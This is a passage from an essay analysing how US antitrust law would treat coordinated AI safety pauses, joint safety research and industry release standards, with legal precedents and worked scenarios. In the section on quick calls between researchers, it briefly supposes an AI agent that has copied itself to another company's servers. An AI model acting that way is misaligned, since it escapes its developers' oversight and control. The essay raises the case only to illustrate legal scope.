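The Society also argued that it had only changed the timing of competition, since clients could still bargain after choosing an engineer. The Court answered that bargaining with one seller is not the same as having several sellers compete. Developers could make a better version of this argument, because customers could choose among all their new models once the pause ended. But they would still have to show that the delay helped competition.

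Only five of the eight participating justices joined this reasoning. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but doubted that a professional rule must always promote competition to be lawful. His example was minimum standards of competence for doctors, which may reduce the number of people who can practise.

Eight years later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court applied the majority's reasoning. Dental insurers wanted patients' X-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate. The Federation forbade its members to send them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson. The Federation said that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed.

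The Court declined to use the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, it held that dentists could not agree to withhold something their customers wanted unless the agreement had some benefit for competition, and it found none. It rejected the argument about patient care for two reasons. The argument assumed that informed customers would make dangerous choices, which the Court had already refused to accept from the engineers, and the Federation had no evidence that any patient had been harmed. The U.S. Department of Justice had told the Court that this lack of evidence was enough to decide the case, so the Court did not need the first reason.

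The Court also held that competitors may not collude to stop a practice merely because it is unlawful. Developers therefore could not justify boycotting a rival just by showing that it was breaking a safety law.

*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) makes a safety defence harder still. The Court unanimously upheld an order against limits on education-related benefits for college athletes, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) had asked for more lenient treatment, partly because it pursued educational goals as well as commercial ones. The Court instead applied the ordinary rule of reason and said the NCAA should take that argument to Congress. It did not rule on limits on pay unrelated to education, because the athletes no longer challenged them.

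### How developers might reply

People who never use an AI model could die in an attack that it makes possible. They cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer product, so the Court's belief that competition improves safety does not hold for them. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause for this reason. But an unsafe bridge can also kill people who did not hire the engineer, and the Court made no exception for that. The danger to these people is a good reason for Congress to pass an exemption, but it probably would not persuade a court.

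Developers might instead argue that customers will not trust any model unless all developers follow a common limit. A hospital that cannot judge the risks might delay buying AI until it knows that no developer will rush a release. This argument is legally stronger because it claims a benefit to buyers. In *Alston*, the courts let the NCAA argue that fans preferred college sport because the athletes were amateurs, but the NCAA failed to show that the limits on educational benefits helped preserve that appeal.

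Developers would face the same problem of proof. A sports league cannot exist without common rules, but companies already sell AI models without a coordinated pause. Developers would need evidence that a pause would lead hospitals to buy more and that publishing independent test results would not work just as well.

#### Professional rules

Courts have sometimes been more lenient with professions. In 1975 the Supreme Court suggested that antitrust law might treat some professional rules differently because professions serve the public. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, relied on this to propose that AI engineers could adopt a code of ethics against building unsafe AI. He argued that the code might avoid the per se rule if it came from a professional body, did not directly affect prices or output, and corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability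 to judge safety. He did not claim that it would survive a rule-of-reason case.

One of his examples is *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983). The Association's code told doctors not to associate professionally with anyone who practised unscientific medicine, which it took to include chiropractors. A federal appeals court held that the doctors' concern for scientific medicine was enough to escape the per se rule. It also allowed them a defence if they could show that this concern was genuine, reasonable and their main motive, and that nothing less restrictive would have addressed it.

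A trial judge still ruled against the doctors in 1987, partly because they had not shown that a less restrictive approach, such as educating the public, would have failed. The appeals court upheld the ruling in 1990. Its test is one of the closest things in American law to a safety defence, but it concerned doctors' care for their own patients, and courts in other parts of the country need not follow it.

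Professionals fared better in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), which the dentists eventually won. Their code restricted advertisements about prices and quality, and a lower court had condemned the restrictions after a quick look at their likely effects. The Supreme Court ordered a closer examination, because patients cannot easily judge dentists' work and the rules might protect them from misleading claims. The Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory For Dentists In Supreme Court has Limited Significance* explains that this examination need not be a full study of the market.

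Buyers of AI models also struggle to judge quality. That would support a rule against advertising a model as safe without publishing its test results. It gives less support to a pause, which keeps the model from buyers instead of giving them more information about it. O'Keefe also reads *California Dental* as requiring that the benefits go to consumers, so benefits to the rest of the public would not count.

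O'Keefe's code for AI engineers has precedents. The National Society of Professional Engineers still tells its members to put public safety first, and its ethics board decided that an engineer could not remove emergency exit lights from a building's specifications to save money. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to an engineering code apart from the 1978 case. But if nearly every AI engineer followed a rule to stop work until a certain date, it would have the same effect as a coordinated pause. O'Keefe suggested that engineers would have no financial interest in the code, but many AI engineers own shares in their employers.

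A purely private code would also lack the public supervision that some industries have. According to Lawfare, the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the rules that FINRA writes for American securities brokers. The Commission also requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

#### Joint work that needs a delay

The developers' best reply is that the pause is an ancillary restraint, because a court could accept that argument without deciding whether competition is too dangerous. In the bakery case, the seller's promise not to compete was lawful because it covered only a limited time and area. A pause would also have to end once it was no longer necessary for the joint work.

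This reply suits a pause to test a model or repair a known fault, but not the broader pause that Anthropic described, which would give society and alignment research time to catch up with AI. Catching up could take years, and no joint project would show when it was finished.

### A 60-day delay

Suppose developers A, B and C discover that their next models can help an attacker take over the pumps at a water-treatment plant. A has records of attempted attacks, B has a promising filter and C has a realistic simulation of a plant. Together they can build and test a fix in 60 days, while each would need 150 days alone.

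They sign a contract to share this work and not to release the new models until the fix is ready or 60 days have passed, whichever comes first. After that, each decides for itself. Their current models stay on sale at unchanged prices.

Whether the agreement is an output restraint depends on what the companies would have done separately. If each would have waited until it had its own fix, the agreement gets the new models to customers 90 days sooner, but if each would have released its model immediately, the agreement delays them by 60 days. Each developer's published safety policy would be important evidence. A policy that forbids releasing such a model without a fix would support the developers, while a clause that lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival does so first would help the plaintiffs.

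The developers would also have to explain why sharing the work required a joint delay. C might say it would not have shared its simulation if A could have used it for a month, released first and taken C's customers. The plaintiffs could reply that C should have charged A for it. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the developers would have a fair chance of winning if they could show they would have waited anyway. Their best argument would be that customers got the models sooner, even though the main reason for the fix was to protect people who drink the water.

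Suppose the pause has no end date and lasts until all three developers agree to end it. Each can then block the others' releases, much as the American carmakers allegedly could with smog devices. If B's new model is the weakest, B has a commercial reason to keep finding problems. If the fix is ready on day 60 but the pause lasts until day 200, the joint project cannot justify the last 140 days.

If the companies agree to wait 60 days but work on the fix separately, they have no joint project and get no fix any sooner. The public might still be safer, but the developers would be making the same argument as the engineers in 1978 and would run a much greater risk of per se condemnation.

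**Prices rise.** Suppose all three raise their monthly price from $20 to $25 during the pause. If they agreed to do so, that is price fixing, and protecting the water plants is no defence. If each decided alone, the increase is lawful, but the plaintiffs could use it as evidence that the pause weakened competition. With ten million subscribers each, the three companies would collect an extra $300 million in two months. If a court found that the agreement caused the whole increase, treble damages would be $900 million.

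If a fourth developer, D, already has a fix and releases its protected model while A, B and C wait, customers can switch to it and the pause does them less harm. But the plaintiffs will ask why A, B and C did not license D's fix. If they could have installed it in ten days, the other 50 days of the pause are hard to justify.

If A, B and C persuade D to wait as well, they are keeping a working safeguard off the market, as the American government accused the carmakers of doing. If they ask cloud companies to refuse D computing power until it agrees, they are organizing a group boycott. Alaga and Schuett's scheme could also stop D, because D's model is similar to the ones that failed. To avoid this, the scheme would have to let D continue as soon as D's model passed the test.

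## Joint research laws

In the water-plant example, three developers agreed to build a fix together and not to release their models until the fix was ready. An American statute reduces the legal risk of building the fix together, but it does not protect the agreement to delay release.

In October 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which lowered the legal risk of joint research in every industry. Its supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits and per se condemnation was holding back American technology, as Felstead recounts. They had a good example in the car industry. In 1967 Ford and Mobil had set up a joint programme to develop low-emission petrol vehicles, and other car and oil companies later joined. *Inter-Industry Cooperative Research and the Government* credits the programme with numerous contributions to emission control, but reports that the consent decree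 in the smog case hurt it. The court relaxed that decree for the carmakers two years before Congress passed the Act.

Congress extended the Act to joint manufacturing in the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, and to bodies that write technical standards in 2004.

### What the Act offers

The amended text, the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, defines a joint venture broadly. Two or more companies can qualify by experimenting together, developing engineering techniques, testing prototypes, making a product, or exchanging and analysing research information. They do not have to set up a new company. The venture may keep its work secret, patent its results and license them.

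When a plaintiff sues a company for making or carrying out a contract for such a venture, courts must apply the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, even if the suit is under a similar state law. They must consider competition in research and development as well as in finished products, so a plaintiff could argue that a venture had reduced safety research before anyone had sold anything based on it.

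This protection is automatic, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, but a venture must file a notice to avoid treble damages. One member can file for all, within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notice goes to the Justice Department and the FTC, names the members, and describes the venture's nature and objectives. The government publishes the names and a general description and keeps the rest confidential. If the membership changes, the venture has 90 days to report it.

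A notified venture that loses in court pays for the actual harm, plus interest and the plaintiff's legal costs. If the harm were $50 million, the venture would owe $50 million before interest and costs, instead of the $150 million it would owe without notification. The venture can recover its own legal costs if the plaintiff's claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

The Act does not exempt anyone from antitrust law. Customers can still sue a venture, the government can still ask a court to stop it, and either can win under the rule of reason. Filing a notice does not mean the government has approved the venture. The limit on damages does not apply to conduct that violates a court order from an earlier antitrust case over the same conduct, if the court issued the order after the Act took effect. The Act does not change Article 101, so a venture that affects European customers needs a separate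 defence under that article.

### The eight exclusions

Congress excluded eight kinds of conduct from the definition of a joint venture. Ordinary antitrust law applies to them, including treble damages and possibly the per se rule, but they are not automatically illegal.

| Excluded conduct | What the Act still protects | AI example outside the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchanging information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution | Information the venture reasonably needs | Telling a rival what an unreleased model will cost |
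| 2. Restricting, requiring or otherwise coordinating how a member markets, distributes or provides any product or service | Sharing the venture's own products among its members, and licensing its inventions | Agreeing to release no new model before March |
| 3. Restricting or requiring the sale or sharing of inventions from outside the venture, or a member's other research | Limits reasonably required to stop misuse of secrets that members contributed, or of the venture's results | Promising not to develop a competing safety test |
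| 4. Dividing a market with a competitor | Nothing | One developer sells to hospitals and the other to banks |
| 5. Exchanging information on production outside the venture | Information the venture reasonably needs | Comparing training schedules out of curiosity |
| 6. Restricting, requiring or otherwise coordinating production outside the venture | Decisions about the venture's own production | Agreeing to build no model above a certain size |
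| 7. Using existing facilities for the venture's production | Production of a new product or technology | Moving two existing chatbots into one member's data centre to run them jointly |
| 8. Restricting or requiring a member's other activities, alone or with others | Limits the venture reasonably needs | Forbidding members to advise governments separately |

The exclusions remove particular activities from the Act's protection, so one unprotected clause should not expose the rest of a research contract.

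### Restrictions on a member's other research

Exclusion 3 would deny the Act's protection to an agreement like the carmakers' alleged promise not to compete in pollution research. The exclusion is justified. If companies promise to study a problem only through a joint team, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the team is slow because the problem is hard or because its members want to delay. A company that also runs its own laboratory may find an answer sooner and embarrass the others.

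If the Act had existed in 1955, it would probably have protected the engineers' committee when it tested devices and compared results. It would not have protected the rule on sharing patents bought from outsiders, or the requirement that a carmaker license devices invented in its own laboratory to the others, because those inventions came from outside the venture. The alleged agreement on installation dates would have fallen under exclusions 2 and 6, since it restricted what each company built and sold.

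The exception for secrets matters when AI developers test each other's models. If OpenAI lets Anthropic test an unreleased model, it will want Anthropic to promise not to train its own models on the outputs. That promise restricts Anthropic's other research, but it protects something OpenAI contributed, so it probably falls within the Act. A promise to stop studying the same kind of model would go much further than needed to protect that contribution.

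Companies can also let their own research shrink without promising anything. A developer might close its team for detecting sabotage because the joint team seems good enough, and none of the exclusions would apply. The Act also doesn't forbid members to set a joint research budget. In the spillover model, such a budget leads to less research when little knowledge spills over. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* records the general objection that joint ventures weaken the competition that innovation needs. A court can consider this effect under the Act, but a plaintiff would have to prove it.

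### What the carmakers did next

In 1989, two years after the smog judgment expired, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler joined 14 oil companies in the Auto/Oil Air Quality Improvement Research Program. The program studied how different fuels affected emissions from different cars. The first phase cost about $15 million, and the sponsors approved another $25 million for a second, according to *Initial Results from the Auto/Oil Air Quality Improvement Research Program* (McCabe, 1993).

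Levine (1990), in *Determining Alternative Fuels Strategies*, described the plans from inside the oil company Amoco. Researchers would run more than 2,200 tests, using 26 kinds of reformulated petrol in 34 ordinary vehicles and three methanol fuels in 20 prototypes. The companies aimed to build a shared set of data rather than an industry position, and they could still prefer different fuels. They asked federal and state regulators for advice on the programme. Oil & Gas Journal's *Study Assesses Fuel Effect on Emissions* reported that they later released their first data in Washington and sent it to the same regulators.

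The results were useful. In one experiment, described in *Effects of Gasoline Sulfur Level on Mass Exhaust Emissions* (1991), researchers ran ten 1989 cars on petrol with 466 parts per million of sulphur and on petrol with 49. The lower-sulphur petrol cut emissions of hydrocarbons by 16%, carbon monoxide by 13% and nitrogen oxides by 9%. *Auto/oil study points way for reformulated gasolines* concluded from the whole first phase that changing the composition of petrol could significantly reduce pollution from cars and light trucks.

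The sulphur result is especially credible because it was inconvenient for most of the sponsors. Oil companies would have to spend money to remove the sulphur. But carmakers had an interest in showing that fuel was part of the problem, which made it harder for the two industries to suppress the result together.

The programme's finding on methanol deserves more suspicion. Oil & Gas Journal's *Auto-Oil Research Finds No Immediate Benefits in Use of Gasoline-Methanol Blend* (1992) reported that fuel that was 85% methanol would cost substantially more than petrol without improving air quality much. The finding may well have been correct, but it suited companies that sold petrol, and Levine had been arguing against methanol before the tests were finished. A venture should publish enough data for outsiders to check a result like this.

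The three carmakers also formed the United States Council for Automotive Research (USCAR) in 1992 to manage their joint research. A year later the federal government joined them in the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles, which aimed to develop a family car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of fuel. On 30 October 1996 General Motors filed notices under the Act for two of the partnership's technical teams, one for manufacturing and one for electronics. Both notices named all three carmakers, and the manufacturing notice appears in the Federal Register as *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1996).

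In 2000 each company showed a prototype that could travel about 70 miles or more on a gallon, but none put its prototype on sale. The government replaced the partnership in 2002. By then Toyota and Honda, which had not taken part, were selling hybrid cars in the United States. The American companies had a plausible excuse, since the prototypes were expensive and petrol was cheap. Their failure to sell the cars is not evidence that they agreed to wait, but the Act can protect a research programme whose results never reach customers.

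### How many ventures have filed

*Federal laboratories as research partners* (Leyden and Link, 1999) reports that companies had filed notices for nearly 600 research ventures by the late 1990s. That is about 40 a year. Filings peaked in 1995 and have since become rare. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2015–2024* lists 152 first-time filings in ten years, falling from 32 in 2015 to 9 in 2023, then rising to 15 in 2024.

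Since filing is optional, these figures don't show how much joint research companies do. Some ventures may see so little risk of a lawsuit that they don't file. The figures do suggest that few companies now think they need to file a notice before working with a rival.

### Three AI safety projects

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's released models. This kind of testing easily fits the Act's definition if the companies work under a contract. It carries little antitrust risk anyway, because released models reveal few commercial secrets.

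Testing unreleased models would be more useful, since the developer could fix a problem before anyone was exposed to it. It would also show a rival what the developer plans to release. The Act would protect the exchange of information that the testers reasonably need, such as a description of the model's safeguards. They don't need to know the model's price, and they usually don't need its exact release date.

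A shared library of dangerous-capability tests should qualify too. Each developer might contribute 200 questions that test whether a model can help design a pathogen, and all could then use the full set. Felstead thinks designing red-teaming methods together and exchanging technical benchmarks would probably fall within the Act. The members could keep the questions secret to help prevent the answers from ending up in training data.

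However, the Act would probably not protect a rule that every member must run the tests before releasing a model. Exclusion 2 covers agreements that set requirements for a member's products as well as agreements that restrict them. Such a rule is a minimum standard and might well be lawful under the ordinary rule of reason, but the developers would risk treble damages. They would also lose the Act's protection if they agreed to keep their scores out of advertisements, as the carmakers did with recycling.

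The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks is a third activity that fits these laws well, because its members are collecting and analysing research information. Distillation is harder to fit under them. According to Just Security, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported in 2026 that Chinese developers had used deceptive methods to copy their models on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. Meserole testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead over foreign models from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six.

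If a distiller spreads its questions over a thousand accounts at each of three developers, each developer sees only part of the copying, and all three may miss the pattern. They could find it by comparing account details, network addresses, behaviour and hashed prompts (coded versions that show whether prompts match without revealing the text). Research on how to detect distillation from such data should qualify as a joint venture, though the members would have to share no more about their customers than the research needs.

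Blocking the accounts together is riskier. If three developers agree to cut off any customer that one of them reports, they are restricting whom each member serves, which exclusion 2 covers. A university that sends a million unusual questions for an honest experiment could lose access to all three models because of one mistaken report. The developers have a much better defence if each receives the warning and makes its own decision.

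### Quick calls between researchers

Just Security objects that the Act does not suit how AI researchers work. A researcher who discovers a serious weakness on Friday afternoon may want to call a counterpart at another company immediately. A formal contract often takes too long to arrange, and without one the notice procedure is generally unavailable. Researchers may not ask permission if they expect a long legal review.

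The wording of the Act supports this objection. As Felstead points out, the definition of a joint venture seems broad enough to include cooperation without a contract, but the Act guarantees the rule of reason only to people "making or performing a contract". Two researchers who call each other without a contract may therefore get no protection.

A standing venture could solve much of the problem. Suppose five developers sign a contract to study attacks on their models and develop defences. The contract names 20 researchers at each company who may call each other at any time, and lists subjects they may not discuss, such as prices and release dates. Lawyers review the arrangement once. When a researcher later finds a weakness on a Friday, calling the others about it is part of carrying out the contract.

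The 90-day notice need not delay the developers either. The limit on damages can cover work the venture did before the notice took effect, as long as the plaintiff sues afterward. The developers could start talking the day after signing and file the notice a month later. They would risk treble damages only if someone sued them before the notice took effect.

If the Forum's members did not file a notice for their March 2025 information-sharing agreement within 90 days, they could sign a new agreement for distillation research and file a notice for that one. A standing venture helps a startup much less if the startup has not joined by the time it discovers a weakness. The venture would also have to describe its purpose carefully, because a notice about jailbreaks might not cover a call about an agent that has copied itself to another company's servers.

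Some lawyers will still advise against the call, because a case under the rule of reason can take years even if the developers win. But lack of time is a weak reason for established developers not to have a contract drafted in advance.

### Could the Act cover a joint delay?

The Act can cover a delay in something the venture itself makes. If three developers jointly build a filter against attacks on water plants, they can agree to test it for two months before any of them receives it. If they train a model together purely for safety research, they can agree to stop training it. The Act limits damages for joint production only if the venture's main production facilities are in the United States and any foreign owner comes from a country whose law treats American companies equally in such ventures.

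The Act does not cover an agreement to hold back the members' own models. Felstead thinks the Act's exclusion of output restrictions probably applies to development pauses. Exclusions 2 and 6 make no exception for limits that the research needs. So in the water-plant example, the developers could not bring the 60-day wait under the Act by proving that C would not have shared its simulation without A's promise to wait. They would have to defend the wait as an ancillary restraint under ordinary law, with treble damages at stake, although the Act would still protect their work on the fix.

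The developers might try to use the exception for secrets by having A promise not to train a similar model for 60 days, so that it cannot misuse C's simulation. But a model that A trains is also a product, and exclusion 6 covers any agreement that restricts production outside the venture. The promise would also be unnecessary to protect C's secrets if A could keep the simulation away from the team training its model.

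## Safety standards that shut out rivals

The joint research statute also protects some organizations that write technical standards, but not the companies that sit on their committees. Congress had good reason to exclude the companies, because some have used safety standards to keep a rival's product off the market.

A safety standard can help buyers. A hospital cannot test every AI model itself, but it can ask which models have passed a shared test. The test also helps new companies, since a buyer who cannot judge safety may otherwise choose the best-known company.

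A safety standard can exclude a good product. Companies that help write the standard can include a test that only their own products can pass. A certifier with ties to a competitor can fail a product that should pass. Certification can cost so much that only a company with millions of customers can afford it. Companies that control something a rival needs can agree to deal only with certified firms.

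### Refusing to deal with those who fail

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested burners in its laboratories and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the company alleged that it had submitted its burner twice without getting the seal, although the burner was safer and more efficient than some that had it. It said the tests were not objective and that competitors influenced them. Two gas utilities in the Association refused to supply gas for the burner because it had no seal.

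The lower courts dismissed the suit. The appeals court reasoned that the public had not suffered, since overall sales of gas burners had not fallen. The Supreme Court reversed, because nobody will buy a burner, however good, without gas to run it. The case had not gone to trial, so the ruling does not show that the tests were biased.

The utilities' refusal to supply gas for the burner did more damage than the lack of the Association's seal. If the utilities had supplied gas to everyone, customers who distrusted the Association could still have bought the burner. The U.S. Supreme Court later noted that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on the standard itself. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the gas supply is access to computing power.

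Some exclusions do much less harm. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply shops in the Pacific Northwest. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific Stationery without notice, a hearing or a stated reason. Pacific, which had sales of about $7.6 million, could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices as before, but it lost its share of the profits, which had come to about $10,000 that year.

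An appeals court had condemned the expulsion under the per se rule because Pacific had no chance to contest it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the per se rule would apply to an expulsion like this only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something that firms need to compete. Earlier boycotts that the Court had condemned per se often cut a firm off from a necessary supply, facility or market, and the companies behind them were frequently dominant. These boycotts also generally had no plausible benefit for competition. A boycott need not have all of these features to be illegal per se.

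The lack of a hearing made no legal difference, because an ordinary expulsion does not become illegal merely for being done without one. A boycott that is illegal per se remains illegal even after a fair hearing.

Under this test, a startup that the Frontier Model Forum refused to admit would probably have to prove its case under the rule of reason, since it could still train and sell models. Its case would be stronger if it could not keep its models safe without knowing about the jailbreaks that members share with each other. If the largest cloud companies and developers agreed to deny computing power to anyone without a safety certificate, a court would be much more likely to apply the per se rule.

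### Competitors on the committee

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). The code requires a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, because an overheated boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Then Hydrolevel introduced one with a time delay, and in early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

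John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking the Society whether a device with a time delay met the code. James helped draft the question and Hardin wrote the answer, which in effect declared Hydrolevel's device unsafe. A full-time employee of the Society signed the answer, which went out on the Society's stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to discourage customers from buying the device.

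The Society argued that it should not be liable for what volunteers had done for their own benefit, but the Court held it liable because the two men appeared to speak for it and its reputation led customers to believe them. The Society was also in the best position to prevent the abuse. If it were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out what its committees were doing. After a second trial on damages, Hydrolevel received a settlement of $4.75 million.

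Something similar could easily happen in AI. A standard might require developers to monitor their agents "continuously", and a small developer's system might check one action in ten. A committee member from a larger rival could arrange for someone to ask the committee whether that is enough, then help write the answer that it isn't. Few outsiders would notice, because the text of the standard would not have changed.

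The steel industry used a cruder method in the dispute behind *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1988. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law, and many insurers will not cover buildings that don't meet it. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Indian Head proposed adding its plastic conduit, and an expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

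Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, worked with other steel companies to recruit 230 people to join the Association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied's 155 recruits included the wife of a sales director. The companies paid more than $100,000 in expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people when to vote. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, the opposition would have had about 164 votes. The Association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, finding that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

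A jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. This belief had some scientific basis, since the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the Association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million in damages, or $11.4 million after trebling.

Allied argued before the Supreme Court that the protection for lobbying should cover its conduct because so many governments copied the code. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the Association was a private body and some of its decision-makers stood to gain from keeping a product out. The Court set no general rules on when such conduct is illegal, but it said that following an association's rules does not by itself show that a company's conduct is lawful if those rules fail to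 keep members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

This is consistent with *Northwest*, where the lack of a fair procedure did not matter because the purchasing cooperative saved its members money however it treated Pacific. A safety standard is useful to buyers only if it reflects expert judgement about safety, and a biased procedure removes their reason to trust that it does.

### The 2004 Act

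Standards bodies complained that lawsuits like these could ruin them even if they had done nothing wrong. Congress responded with the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*, which amended the joint research statute to give qualifying bodies the same protection as joint research ventures. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and they don't face treble damages if they file a notice within 90 days of starting work on a standard. The protection covers writing, revising and interpreting a standard, and using it to certify products.

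To qualify, a body's procedures must have five attributes, which the Act's findings help to explain:

- openness: people whom the standard will affect hear about it and can take part
- balance of interests: no single group dominates the work
- due process: anyone affected can state a position and have the body consider it
- an appeals process: they can challenge a decision that goes against them
- consensus: participants substantially agree on all material points after considering every objection

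The Act does not protect agreements to fix prices or divide markets, or exchanges of commercial information that the standard does not reasonably need.

It also does not protect the companies taking part, which can gain a great deal if a standard excludes a rival. The definition of a standards body excludes its participants, and a separate clause preserves the ordinary liability of anyone who works on a standard for a business likely to benefit directly from it. Congress reasoned that the bodies themselves, which plaintiffs often name as co-defendants, gain nothing from antitrust violations and have little money to defend themselves.

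If the Act had existed in 1971, and the engineering society had qualified and filed a notice, it would have owed Hydrolevel only its actual losses. McDonnell & Miller would still have faced treble damages. This division is sensible, but it means a developer cannot reduce its own liability just by moving a discussion into a standards body.

### Would the Frontier Model Forum qualify?

The closest precedent comes from cybersecurity. In 2018, NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and several of its members, including companies whose products NSS tested (Contreras, 2019, *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*). NSS alleged that they had written standards that put some testers at a disadvantage and then refused to deal with testers who did not comply.

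The organization argued that the 2004 Act protected it from per se liability. In June 2019 the Justice Department urged the court not to dismiss the per se claims on that basis, because the organization's membership might not be balanced. According to the complaint, the members were mainly security companies, with only a few testers.

The Frontier Model Forum has an even narrower membership. All six members build frontier models, their representatives sit on its board, and companies that only buy or test models cannot join. It would probably fail the balance requirement if it wrote a formal standard today. The Forum invites public comments on its jailbreak ratings, which makes the work more open, but commenters do not vote on the result.

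The meaning of balance is less clear. ASTM International, a large standards body, requires users, consumers and members with a general interest to have at least as many votes as producers. But Contreras doubts that such quotas work, since small groups of industry experts often do the detailed drafting and consumers rarely have the time or money to take part. He notes that the government's original 1980 policy emphasized inviting every interested group rather than fixing each group's share of the votes. The Forum would have trouble meeting even that looser standard, because its membership rules exclude most interested groups.

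The Forum could keep sharing research among its members and leave formal standards to a separate body that includes hospitals, security researchers, startups and developers who publish their models' weights. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning their own standards body, to launch by early 2027. If those three companies control the votes, it will have the same problem as the Forum.

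### A release standard for AI models

Suppose five large developers write a standard for releasing AI models. To get a certificate, a developer must pay an outside auditor $4 million to examine each new model. The developer must also monitor every request to the model and be able to cut off users who try to misuse it. These controls work only if the model stays on the developer's own servers.

Each of the five has ten million subscribers paying $20 a month and releases one model a year. The $4 million audit costs each of them 40 cents per subscriber, or less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A small developer with 20,000 subscribers at the same price earns $4.8 million a year, so the same audit would take 83% of its revenue.

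Whether the small developer should have to pay for a full audit depends on what its model can do. If the model only summarizes insurance claims and cannot help anyone design a pathogen, a cheap screening test could show that, and a full audit would protect nobody. But if the model could help design a pathogen, it would be just as useful to an attacker however few other customers it had. A full audit would then be reasonable, but it need not ruin the company. If all six developers shared the $24 million cost of their audits in proportion to revenue, the small one would pay about $9,600. Each large developer would pay about $800,000 more than before, or 8 cents per subscriber.

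A developer that publishes its weights could not meet the second requirement however much it spent, because once people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot see their requests or cut them off. Even a harmless model would fail the requirement, which would hurt hospitals that want to run a model on their own computers to keep patient records private, and researchers who need the weights to study how the model works.

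The requirement addresses a real danger. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model on its servers can quickly add a filter or withdraw the model, but a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and users can often remove the safeguards that came with them. The standard is flawed because it requires one particular safeguard instead of a test for the danger.

A better standard would set a result. For example, a skilled team might get $100,000 to strip out a model's safeguards, and the model would pass if it still gave no useful help with a listed set of attacks. An open-weight model could pass because it was not capable enough, or because its developer had kept dangerous material out of its training data. The risk would then justify different treatment for different models:

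| Model | Small developer, model on its own servers | Developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot help with the listed attacks | Screening test only | Screening test after attempts to modify the model |
| Can help with them | Full audit and monitoring, with shared costs | No publication of the weights, but customers can use the model on monitored servers |

Only the bottom right cell keeps a type of product off the market, and even there the developer can still sell access to its model. The electrical code eventually narrowed its restrictions on plastic conduit in a similar way. The Association approved it for buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. The earlier ban in small buildings had been hard to justify by the risk of toxic fumes in high-rise fires.

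The table shows what the risk would justify, but American courts might not let the companies enforce it. The companies would run little antitrust risk if they published an honest test and its results and let customers decide. They would run more if they promised each other not to release models that failed, since O'Keefe notes that a joint refusal to make certain products is usually illegal per se. If they asked cloud companies not to host an open-weight rival, they would be doing much the same thing as the gas utilities allegedly did. Since the engineers' case of 1978, arguing that the rival's model endangers the public would be a poor defence, so a government is better placed than the rival's competitors to ban a dangerous model.

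### Do large developers want rules that keep rivals out?

Some critics think the safety proposals are meant to exclude rivals. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, makes this argument about Anthropic in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026). In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the federal government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argues that only wealthy companies could afford the tests, that a ten-person startup could not cope with complex rules, and that restrictions on open models would push customers towards companies like Anthropic.

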